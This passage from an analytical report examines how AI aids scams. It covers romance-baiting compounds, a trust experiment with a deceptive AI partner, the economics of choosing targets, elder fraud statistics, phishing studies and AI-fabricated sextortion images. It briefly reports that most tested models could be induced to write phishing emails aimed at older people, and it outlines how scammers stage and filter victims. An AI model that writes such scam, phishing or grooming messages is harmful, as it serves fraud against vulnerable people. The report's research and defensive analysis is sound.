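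Evidence from a real online retailer suggests smaller effects on spending. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which the retailer added generative AI to different parts of its service. Where sales rose, the proportion of visitors who bought something increased by 1% to 22%, but buyers spent about as much as before. New and infrequent customers responded most. Some of the increase probably came from helping people find what they wanted, so it can't all be attributed to persuasion, and even less of it to manipulation.

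## Trust built over days of conversation, and what automation saves

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far lasted minutes and asked for little more than a signature or a small sum. A romance-baiting scam takes weeks and can cost the victim their savings. The scammer first wins the victim's affection or friendship and only later mentions an investment, so the factual claims that explain much of AI's success in policy debates matter less. Gangs already run these scams with human workers. AI would make the scams worse if it won people's trust more reliably than those workers do, or if it won nearly as much trust for less money.

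In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) investigated both possibilities. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as victims of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so they are not a random sample of the industry.

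### Three stages and a division of labour

Gressel and colleagues call the stages of the scam hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers write to large numbers of strangers, often with a text that seems meant for someone else, and find out who has money and who seems lonely or trusting. In the line stage, a worker poses as a successful, attractive friend or partner. They write every day for weeks or months, take an interest in the person's life and gradually bring up investing. In the sinker stage, a senior member of the gang steers the victim to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits and may pay out small sums at first. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the platform demands fees or reports errors until the victim runs out of money or gives up. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

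The gangs run this work through "companies" that have personnel departments, training courses, manuals and quotas. Several companies share a compound, which provides offices, dormitories and food. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many workers came for a job that did not exist and cannot leave. Managers threaten them with violence when they miss their quotas and keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for necessities. *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) calls the system "paid but forced labor". Scam centres also operate in Latin America, Africa and Europe, and *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes some in prisons, flats and villas.

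In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the hook and line stages, which consist mostly of scripted text conversation. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues reconstructed these numbers from insiders' accounts and staffing data. The proportions may differ in other divisions, but splitting the work by stage seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described junior workers routinely passing victims on to someone else.

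These handovers make automation easier. The victim trusts a character, and several people may already take turns writing as that character. A gang can therefore give part of the conversation to software without changing anything the victim sees.

### What the workers use AI for

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate messages, polish drafts and draft replies based on the conversation so far, copying text into ChatGPT and pasting the result into the chat. One spoke no English and depended on it entirely. Fewer than 35% described trials of fuller automation, such as software that wrote opening messages or helped one worker answer several victims at once.

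Other investigations found similar uses. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) carries a Reuters interview with a man who worked among hundreds of forced labourers in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. He said many of them used the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has described a scam network that used ChatGPT to translate and generate conversations with its targets.

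Some gangs also buy specialised software. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined programs that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One translated chats into more than 100 languages and included a chatbot that helped workers pass as members of a profession they knew nothing about. Another collected conversations from 15 platforms on one screen, suggested or sent replies, and let workers hand targets to each other. Supervisors could also use AI to monitor the workers. Much of this evidence comes from the programs' code and advertising, so it shows what the software could do but not how often workers let it reply on its own.

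Human workers with these tools can already contact very large numbers of people. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, according to *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. Records he smuggled out showed about 50,000 targets in one month. That is nearly 1,700 a day, so most probably received little more than an opening message.

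Gressel and colleagues found that gangs were increasingly automating the hook stage and the beginning of the line stage, but nobody told them of an AI that ran the whole line stage or a complete scam. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. They also said that gangs reserve the sinker stage for their most skilled people, since one mistake there can waste weeks of work.

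### Seven days with two strangers

To test whether an AI could handle the line stage alone, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for what they said was a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person from the lead researcher's university and the other was an AI that the volunteers believed was human. Both partners followed a plan for building a friendship, adapted from scammers' manuals and victims' chats but without the romance. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told the volunteers the truth afterwards.

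Thirty-two people started, and the 22 who finished then rated each partner on statements about trust, such as whether they could talk freely to that person. The AI scored significantly higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), sense of connection (p = 0.020) and the average of all the trust scales (p = 0.007). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in online conversation (p = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those two differences.

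On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One participant wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real" after learning the truth.

The result for trust is stronger than the result for the app. Every participant rated both partners, so the comparison does not depend on how trusting each person was. Gressel and colleagues give no p-value for the app result. Under a standard test for paired answers, the difference would be statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If just one of them refused the AI's app, the p-value would rise to 0.07.

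The two requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app that its character had supposedly helped to improve. Some participants may have installed the productivity app because they found it more useful, or as a favour to a friend.

The human partners were not professional scammers and had six hours of training, whereas workers in a compound may have months of practice and a strong fear of failure. Gressel and colleagues conclude that real scammers would probably do better. But a worker with 100 open chats can give each person very little attention, so a comparison with real compounds could favour either side.

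Nearly a third of the volunteers dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. If those who left dislike chatting with strangers, results from the remaining 22 would overstate how much the public would trust either partner. The comparison between the AI and the human would be biased only if one of the two had driven people away.

The setting made it easier for both partners to gain trust. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, and the volunteers had agreed to talk to them every day. A real scammer starts as a stranger whom the target can ignore, and asks the target to send money instead of downloading something for free. Most participants were educated and had ties to a university, which may have made them harder to deceive than some real victims. The conversations also lasted only a week, while some scams last months, although Koorimannil's supervisors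 gave him only four days to make each victim fall in love.

Some participants suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know they were deceived. The signs may also have been visible all along to anyone who had reason to look. However, the participants had a human partner to compare the AI with, which a scam victim usually lacks.

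### Memory, initiative and attention

An ordinary chatbot replies only when the user writes, and it does not register that a new day has begun. In a long exchange, it can also lose track of what the user said earlier. Gressel and colleagues built a system that kept summaries of previous days and could restart a conversation after a long silence.

Memory lets a correspondent ask how yesterday's job interview went. Initiative matters because a friend who never writes first soon seems indifferent. Constant attention may be the hardest of the three for a human scammer, who gets tired and has other chats to answer, while an AI can send every person a considered reply at any hour. One participant called the AI a very good listener who was interested in everything he said.

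The experiment tested these features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Memory may matter less than it seems. The AI once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again, yet people accepted a simple apology. In the relationship-advice study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot either. The number of messages participants sent to the AI is consistent with attention mattering more, but people also write more to someone they already like.

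Commercial content filters failed to recognise simulated scams of this kind because a friendly, attentive conversation contains little that looks criminal. These conversations also take up the gang's working time, and most of the people the gang talks to will never pay.

### When a target is worth the effort

A scammer who answers everyone will spend most of the time on people who lose interest or see through the story. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, set out the economics of choosing whom to pursue. In simplified form, a target is worth pursuing when

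p × L > C

where p is the chance of success, L is the amount the gang expects to take if it succeeds, and C is the cost of the attempt. If a conversation costs $100 and a successful scam brings in $10,000, the gang makes a profit only on people with a better than 1% chance of paying.

Suppose that 10,000 people answer a gang's opening messages, and that each victim would lose $10,000. The gang judges that the 100 most promising people each have a 5% chance of paying, the next 900 a 0.5% chance and the remaining 9,000 a 0.05% chance. A conversation is therefore worth an average of $500, $50 or $5 to the gang, depending on the group.

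| Cost of one conversation | People worth pursuing | Expected victims | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 5 | $40,000 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | $85,000 |
| $1 | 10,000 | 14 | $130,000 |

When conversation costs less, the gang can profitably pursue less promising targets too. If the cost falls a hundredfold, the gang pursues a hundred times as many people, but the number of victims less than triples because the gang was already pursuing the most likely victims.

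Cheap conversation is of little use to the gang if it works badly. If an AI cut the cost from $100 to $10 but also halved everyone's chance of paying, the profit would be $37,500, slightly less than with human workers. An AI that still cost $100 but doubled that chance would raise the profit to about $90,000. Gangs therefore have reason to keep skilled people on their most valuable victims even when software is much cheaper. The trust result, if it holds for real victims, also matters at least as much as the price of AI.

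### Why scammers filter people early

Herley used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many fraudulent emails contained absurd stories about fortunes in West Africa. In one online collection, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other countries in the region. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A more believable email would attract more replies, many of them from people who would back out before paying. Herley argues that the absurd version puts those people off at the start and leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

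This is a mathematical argument, and Herley did not ask scammers why they wrote as they did. The compound workers' accounts support the general idea, because they describe deliberate filtering. Workers had to find out a person's job, family situation and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then decided whether to continue. A team would probably have continued with the lonely widower with savings in the first invented case.

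The rarer good prospects are, the choosier a scammer has to be. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failed attempt costs, and the scammer can tell a good prospect from a bad one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is a good prospect, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of the good prospects. If only one in a hundred is, that figure falls to 34%. Making good prospects ten times rarer therefore cuts the share of the whole population that loses money 24-fold, from 8.2% to 0.34%.

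Cheaper conversation has the opposite effect. If the cost of an attempt fell tenfold in the second case, Herley's formula implies that the scammer would again pursue about 80% of the good prospects. Scammers would also have less reason to put off doubtful people, so their opening messages might become more believable.

Low costs would help small gangs in particular. A scammer who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000. Those failures would cost $20,000 at Herley's figure of $20 an attempt, which could end the business, but only $200 at 20 cents an attempt. Cheap automation would also weaken a defence that Herley discusses, wasting scammers' time with fake victims, because each fake victim would cost the scammer very little.

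### Finding people and collecting the money

An AI can gain someone's trust only if that person replies. OpenAI describes scammers who send messages and advertisements widely and then work on whoever responds. They need accounts to do this, and platforms keep closing them. *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025) reports that Meta had disrupted nearly 8 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, as of November, and had banned over 6.8 million such accounts on WhatsApp between January and June. These figures also show that the gangs managed to open millions of accounts.

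Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that a profile set up with someone's identity documents often cost $70 to $100. Suppose the invented gang pays $75 for each account and gets 25 replies before the platform closes it. Each reply then costs $3, so 10,000 replies cost $30,000. If an AI conversation costs $1, getting a reply now costs three times as much as the conversation that follows. Making the AI free would save the gang another $10,000, but if the platform closed accounts twice as fast, the gang would pay an extra $30,000.

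The gang also has to collect the money in a way that the victim's bank can't reverse. Herley counts a stolen password as a failed attack if the thief can't move the money out of the account. Scam operations receive payments through cash, bank transfers, financial apps and gambling platforms. GI-TOC (2025), a research organisation that studies organised crime, attributes this variety to gaps in regulation and political influence. In the invented example, if banks stopped half of the payments, the profit at $1 a conversation would fall from $130,000 to $60,000, before the cost of accounts, and no further fall in the price of AI could make up the difference.

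### Is AI now cheaper than forced labour?

The insiders who said that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI spoke to the researchers in late 2024 and 2025, and AI prices have fallen a lot since then. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 13 months. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that token prices were falling and that tokens were starting to sell like a commodity.

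These figures may understate the saving for a gang, because each class of model improves over time and a gang only needs a model that is good enough. The experiment's AI relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Another of its analyses found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task. Both analyses used tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the cost of using AI to build a convincing friendship may have fallen at a different rate.

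The cost of forced labour is harder to establish, and no published figures compare it directly with current AI prices. A worker can be cheap per conversation even if guards, food and housing are expensive. If one worker costs a gang $500 a month and keeps up 100 conversations, each conversation costs $5 a month. Suppose an AI of the necessary quality cost $20 a month per conversation in early 2025 and its price fell fivefold each year. It would cost $4 by early 2026 and less than $1 by early 2027. With these invented but plausible numbers, the AI would already be cheaper. The insiders' comparison quite likely no longer holds for simple text conversation, but nobody has shown that it has reversed.

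The scam compounds still have workers. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) reported in February that AI had not yet reduced trafficking into Southeast Asia. The Associated Press investigation found at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. In August, Scherling's *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (2026) reported little sign of decline.

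Several factors may explain why cheaper AI has not replaced the workers. The gangs have already paid for their buildings and trafficking networks, and translation and drafting tools make the existing workers more productive. Captive workers also bring in ransom money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that leaving a compound often required a ransom of thousands of dollars, and one family paid $40,000. But software is much easier to move than a building full of people, so police raids give gangs a reason to automate regardless of wages.

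Ling Li, one of the researchers behind the interviews, told Ang that language models may eventually take over the later stages of these scams. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubted that this would end the trafficking and expected criminals to use their networks for other purposes. Li also warned that governments may lose interest in the gangs once fewer of their own citizens are at risk of ending up in a compound. Police would also find fewer informants, since much of what outsiders know about the scams comes from workers who got out.

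## Scams against older adults

Fraud gangs take money from people of every age, but older people report the largest losses. In 2025, Americans aged 60 and over sent 201,266 complaints of internet crime to the FBI. They reported losing $7.7 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), up from $4.9 billion in 2024. The average loss was $38,500, and 12,444 people lost more than $100,000 each.

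The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, keeps a separate database with much lower totals. People aged 60 and over told the FTC they lost just over $3 billion in 2025, up from about $2.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. Some victims may complain to both agencies, so the two totals should not be added.

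Most victims do not file a complaint, and the FTC estimates that the true cost to older adults in 2025 was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows how many people with very large losses report them. The FTC's report on 2024 (FTC, 2025) cites a study that matched the victims in nine fraud cases with the complaints on file. Only 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study offers little evidence about how often people with much larger losses complain. Yet losses of at least $100,000 made up 70% of the money that older victims reported losing in 2025, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

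### How much of this fraud involves AI

The FBI labelled 3,143 (1.6%) of the complaints from older people as related to AI. These complaints account for $352 million, or 4.5% of the losses. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, so the count can include cases that didn't involve AI and miss cases that did.

The figure can be too high because a mention of AI does not mean that a criminal used it. A victim may only suspect that a photograph was artificial, or may have put money into a trading program that fraudsters falsely advertised as AI. The figure can also be too low because people can't report what they did not notice. The widower in the first invented case, for example, would describe a woman who gave him bad investment advice. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved.

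The FBI first used the label for 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Its tables also don't fully match. The FBI assigns one type of crime to each complaint, but its breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints from people of all ages.

Larger estimates have the same weaknesses. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost people of all ages $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the $893 million in losses labelled as AI-related, and the group estimates that all online crime cost about seven times what people reported to the FBI. Multiplying the $893 million by seven also multiplies any labelling error by seven.

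The timing of the growth also does not show whether AI is driving it. Older people's reported losses to the FTC rose by about 67% in 2021 and 60% in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. Since then, they have risen by 19% to 26% a year. Percentage growth tends to slow as a total grows, but the annual increase in dollars has not clearly sped up either. It was $0.6 billion in both 2022 and 2025. The FBI's total, by contrast, rose by 59% in 2025. AI may have contributed, but so may a greater willingness to file complaints or a few thousand more very large losses.

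### Are older people easier to deceive?

Older people clearly lose more money per complaint. These averages come from dividing the FBI's losses for each age group by its number of complaints:

| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $38,500 |

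The average loss rises steadily from the twenties onwards, with no sudden jump at 60. Savings can explain why people in their fifties lose nearly three times as much as people in their thirties, but failing memory or judgement can't. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the nation's wealth, while millennials hold 11%. A few very large losses push these averages up, but the median loss also grows with age. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites FTC figures for 2024 in which the median was about $417 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for people in their seventies.

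After adjusting for the size of each age group, the FTC found that older adults reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults in 2024. This rate measures how often people reported losses, not how much they lost. In about 74% of fraud reports from older people, the person had lost no money. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report failed attempts, or both.

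A third possibility is that scammers reach the two groups at different rates. Suppose scammers contact 500 of 1,000 young people and deceive 10% of those 500, so 50 lose money. They contact 200 of 1,000 older people and deceive 15% of those 200, so 30 lose money. The older group has fewer victims even though its members are easier to deceive. Complaint figures can't rule this out because nobody records everyone scammers contact.

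The age gap in reported losses depends on the type of scam. Older adults were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to fake technical support, nearly three times as likely to report losing it to a false prize or lottery, 39% more likely to report a loss in a romance scam, and 36% more likely to report a loss to someone posing as a government official. Younger adults more often reported losses in online shopping, job and investment scams. Investment scams still cost older adults the most in total because the individual losses are so large.

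*Bridging the Protection Gap* (Herrera, Van Sickle and Podhradsky, 2024) summarises studies that link older adults' susceptibility to scams to cognitive decline, social isolation and a greater tendency to trust. Other studies point to unfamiliarity with technology and having few competent people to ask for help. Someone who does not know what a real virus warning looks like is an easier target for fake technical support, which fits the fivefold difference.

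But most of these traits apply to only some older people. A 62-year-old who still works in an office and an isolated 88-year-old with dementia both count as "60 and over". The FTC's figures suggest that the risk is concentrated among the oldest. The median loss was $1,650 for people over 80, compared with $900 for everyone aged 60 and over. Someone else, such as a son or daughter, filed about 16% of the reports for people over 80, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. That could mean the people who need help with a complaint are also the easiest to exploit, or that relatives file reports only when the loss is large.

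Scammers have a reason to pursue older people even if older people are no easier to deceive. In the previous section's cost model, a larger expected loss makes it worthwhile to pursue someone who is less likely to pay. Isolation also helps the scammer, because the target has nobody to question the story. It may also make an attentive AI correspondent more appealing, though the seven-day experiment on trust did not test this.

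### The main schemes

The table gives four examples of fraud in which AI could make a difference. Its first three columns of figures cover people aged 60 and over, and the last covers all ages because the FBI does not break down older people's AI-related complaints by type.

| Type of fraud | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2025 | Change in losses from 2024 | Complaints that mention AI (all ages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
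| Investment | 16,926 | $3,519 million | +92% | 6.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 21,333 | $1,041 million | +6% | 1.2% |
| Romance and false relatives | 10,188 | $584 million | +50% | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | 8,628 | $413 million | +99% | 0.8% |

Losses to government impersonation scams grew the fastest, but victims of these scams mention AI the least. This is only weak evidence that AI didn't cause the growth, because the AI label is unreliable, but it shows that a scam can spread quickly without victims noticing any AI.

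### False relatives and cloned voices

In a distress scam, often called a grandparent scam, the caller pretends to be a relative who has had an accident or is in jail and needs money immediately. Fraudsters did this long before AI, relying on sobs, a bad phone line and a frightened listener who supplied the grandchild's name. Voice-cloning software can imitate a particular person from a recording of their speech, which undermines people's automatic check of whether the voice sounds right.

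Cloning a voice also takes more preparation than sending the same text to thousands of strangers, because the caller needs a recording of the right person and has to know who would pay to help them. The scam is highly tailored in whom the caller imitates, but not in the argument.

Reported losses to distress scams are small. Victims of all ages told the FBI that they lost over $5 million to these scams in 2025, while people aged 60 and over reported losing about 700 times as much to investment fraud. The FBI says criminals use voice cloning in distress scams, but it does not count the calls that involve it. The true loss is probably much higher than $5 million, since someone who pays after a phone call may not think of complaining to a centre for internet crime. But even 20 times the reported figure would be only about $100 million.

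Accounts of individual cases often leave it unclear whether AI produced the voice. Herrera and colleagues cite a 2023 hearing of the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging, where a witness testified that a scammer had used voice technology to impersonate a victim's child. The testimony alleges AI use, but a victim's memory of a call is weak evidence of how the caller made the voice, because a panicked parent may also believe an ordinary impostor. Investigators would normally need a recording of the call or the criminal's software to establish that a voice was cloned.

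### Officials, banks and support desks

Other callers claim to be from a government agency, a bank or a technology company. They typically warn that someone has broken into the victim's account and that the victim must move the money at once to keep it safe. The FTC found that many scammers now impersonate more than one organisation in a single scam. For example, a supposed bank employee may transfer the victim to a supposed investigator. Older people lost a median of $2,210 to scams that began with a phone call, compared with $650 to those that began on social media. People over 80 lost far more through phone calls than through any other kind of contact.

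In a case from May 2024, an older person received an email that appeared to come from the FTC and warned of fraud involving their Social Security number. They called the number in the email, and the person who answered told them to transfer $75,000 to resolve the problem. The victim quickly realised it was a scam and reported it, and the FBI got the receiving bank to freeze the whole amount. Nothing in the FTC's account indicates that the criminals used AI, and the scam did not require it.

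Other criminals collect the money in person. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints of couriers picking up gold or cash, with losses of $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. In August 2026, US prosecutors charged a 21-year-old man with wire fraud and money laundering over a cash-and-gold scheme in which they allege nine elderly victims lost $7.5 million (McClallen, 2026, *Nine Elderly Victims Lost $7.5 Million in Alleged Cash-And-Gold Fraud Scheme*).

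AI could let one gang hold many scam phone calls at once and make each caller more believable. Herrera and colleagues imagine a retired man, William, who rings the number in a fake virus warning. An AI answers in an accent like his own and sells him a worthless service plan. The voice reassures William because he associates scammers with foreign accents. The example is a forecast, not a documented case, but it shows a real weakness in advice to listen for an accent or look for spelling mistakes. An AI can remove both signs without making the scammer's story any more plausible.

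### Investment and romance fraud

Fake cryptocurrency investments cost Americans aged 60 and over $2.76 billion in 2025, an average of about $202,000 for each of 13,685 complaints. Many of these are the romance-baiting scams described in the previous section, where insiders reported using ChatGPT to translate and draft messages. These reports are stronger evidence of AI use than a victim's guess because they come from people who worked on the scams, but they do not show how many of the people targeted were older adults.

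According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and to create videos in which a celebrity or company director appears to recommend the investment. The videos may partly explain why investment victims mention AI more often than other fraud victims, since a fake video of a famous person is easier to recognise afterwards than an AI-written text.

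Image generators also weaken a common defence against romance fraud. Scammers have often stolen photographs from real people's profiles, and a suspicious victim could find the original with a reverse image search. In another invented case from Herrera and colleagues, a recent widow called Janet searches for every photograph her online partner has sent and finds nothing, because an AI generated them. Her friends also think the pictures look real, but they advise her not to pay. Her grief and attachment lead her to ignore their advice and send the money.

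Recovery scams target people who have already lost money to a scam. Someone posing as a lawyer or official offers to get the money back for a fee. People aged 60 and over made 2,529 complaints about recovery scams to the FBI in 2025, with losses of $541 million, though this sum may include what they lost in the earlier scam. A fraudster who knows about the first loss needs little further information to write a convincing message.

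### Why court cases reveal little about AI

The US Department of Justice pursued nearly 350 civil and criminal cases of elder fraud and abuse in the year to October 2026. It accused 712 defendants of stealing or trying to steal nearly $4.8 billion, according to Williams (2026), in *DOJ*. Average losses per victim varied widely between cases. The cash-and-gold scheme allegedly cost each victim more than $800,000 on average. Another case, described in GoLocalProv's *Massive Scam Has Ties to RI, Defendants Caused over $5M in Losses* (2026), involved over 400 older people and an average loss of roughly $12,500.

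Such cases provide firm evidence of fraud but seldom of AI use. To convict someone of wire fraud, prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money by deception, whether or not software wrote the lies. They therefore have little reason to investigate AI use unless it helps to identify a defendant, so an indictment may not mention AI even if the criminals used it.

### Testing AI-written emails on older volunteers

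Experiments can establish who wrote a message, which complaints and court files usually can't. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on older people. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to get someone to click a link, reveal information or pay. They also found that most of the six AI models they tested could be induced to write such messages, though some refused much more often than others.

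The study's 108 volunteers were recruited from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, both in California. They had agreed to join a study about emails but did not know that some would be fake. Each received one to three AI-written messages, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Anyone who clicked the link went straight to a page that explained the study.

Twelve people clicked. That gives two rates:

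- **Per person:** 12 ÷ 108 = 11.1%
- **Per email:** 12 ÷ 268 = 4.5%

The rate per person is higher because most people had more than one chance to click. Both rates would matter to a criminal. The rate per email shows how many messages it takes to get a click, and the rate per person shows how much of a group would eventually respond. Both are imprecise because there were so few clicks. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18% for the rate per person.

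The study cannot show that AI writes better phishing emails than people do, because nobody received an email written by a human. A human fraudster's emails might have caught 5% of these volunteers, which would mean the AI did better, or 20%, which would mean it did worse. A fair test would randomly assign volunteers to receive AI-written or human-written emails. It would also have to be much larger, with roughly 800 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 11% and 7%.

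Comparisons between the models are also unreliable. Meta's models wrote 91 of the emails and accounted for 8 of the 12 that succeeded, while the 40 emails from DeepSeek produced no clicks. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of success, 40 emails would still produce no clicks about 16% of the time. The emails also used different stories, and free coffee may have been more tempting than the other offers.

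Clicking a link also does not show that a volunteer would have lost money. The volunteers did not enter a password or send money, and some might have become suspicious on the next page. Heiding and Lermen think their result may understate the danger, because people who know they are in a study about emails, and who receive several within days, may be unusually careful. The result may also overstate it, since volunteers who expect emails from a study may be more willing to open something unfamiliar. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

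The emails were also barely tailored. The published example addresses the recipient by name but could otherwise have been sent to any older person in the area. The study therefore provides evidence about mass phishing but little about what a system could do with someone's history, family or interests.

### Comparing AI with human experts

An earlier experiment, which Heiding and Lermen cite, tested tailoring and included a human comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and others studied spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person. An AI searched the web for information about each participant and wrote an email based on what it found. The 101 participants were not chosen for their age, and each belonged to one of four groups:

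| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, not tailored | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without human help | 54% |
| Written by AI with a human checking and correcting it | 56% |

The AI matched the experts, but with about 25 people in each group, their true rates could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The gap between 12% and 54% is much less likely to be due to chance, but it does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the ordinary emails may also have been less well written.

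Similar shares of people clicked in the two experiments, 11% of the older volunteers and 12% of this study's untailored group, but the experiments used different emails, people and numbers of messages. The similarity may therefore be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that age makes no difference. A study that sent the same tailored and untailored emails to younger and older people would test the effect of age directly.

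Models have improved greatly since the 2024 result, but the AI tested then could already be useful to criminals without outperforming the experts. Spear phishing used to take a skilled person so much time that it was profitable mainly against valuable targets such as company executives. Cheap software could make it profitable to send personal emails to retired people with modest savings as well.

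## Exploitation of minors

People who defraud older adults almost always want money. Some people who exploit children also want money, while others want sexual images or control over the child. An offender can use AI as a tool, like the adult in the second invented case, whose messages to a 14-year-old girl came from software. A companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend, partner or character, can also harm a child even if nobody set it up to hurt anyone.

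### How offenders can use AI

Grooming means gaining a child's trust in order to abuse or exploit them. An adult who poses as a teenager has to write like one, sometimes for weeks. A language model can help with the slang, translate messages, and keep a false age and life story consistent. An image generator can produce photos of a teenager who does not exist.

Exploitation Education's online guide *Sextortion Is Surging* warns that offenders can use AI chat tools to keep several grooming conversations going at once. This is plausible, since workers in scam compounds already use such tools on adults. But the warning is about what the tools make possible, and the main public counts of online crimes against children do not record how often an AI wrote the messages.

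Many offenders also have little use for a false identity. *Sexual extortion young people* (2025) reports a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, an American child-protection charity. One in three victims of sextortion (sexual blackmail) knew the offender offline. A classmate or former partner does not have to invent an age or study the victim's posts to learn what the victim cares about.

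### Blackmail with fabricated images

Sextortion by strangers used to start with persuasion, because the offender had to trick or pressure a child into sending an image. In October 2026, the Canadian tipline Cybertip.ca warned that offenders increasingly skip this step. They use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake sexual image, and a profile picture is often enough (Desai, 2026, *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*). Teenagers told the tipline that the photographs came from platforms including Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord, and many had paid the blackmailer. Desai gives no figures, so the size of the trend is unclear.

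An offender who fabricates the image can begin with coercion, without first winning the child's trust. Children who would never send a picture to a stranger are therefore also at risk. The threat can work even if the child knows the image is fake, because other people may believe it or share it anyway.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit organisation, has described cases in which offenders used fabricated images to pressure children into sending real images or money. This blackmail can be fatal, as in the case CBS News covered in *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*.

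Technology companies have not stopped the growth of sextortion. *As Teen Sextortion Surges, US Tech Companies' Choices Make Abuse Hard to Stop* (Kinetz, 2026) reports on a joint investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, which found that some of the companies' recent changes leave young people even more vulnerable. *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator also found "significant gaps" in platforms' responses, including in their use of software that can recognise the scripts offenders use to coerce victims.

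Such scripts suggest that much of this crime relies on standard wording with little tailoring. A language model could vary the wording and make it harder to detect. It might do less to strengthen the threat itself, since a frightened teenager may give in to a crude message.

### What the helpline figures show

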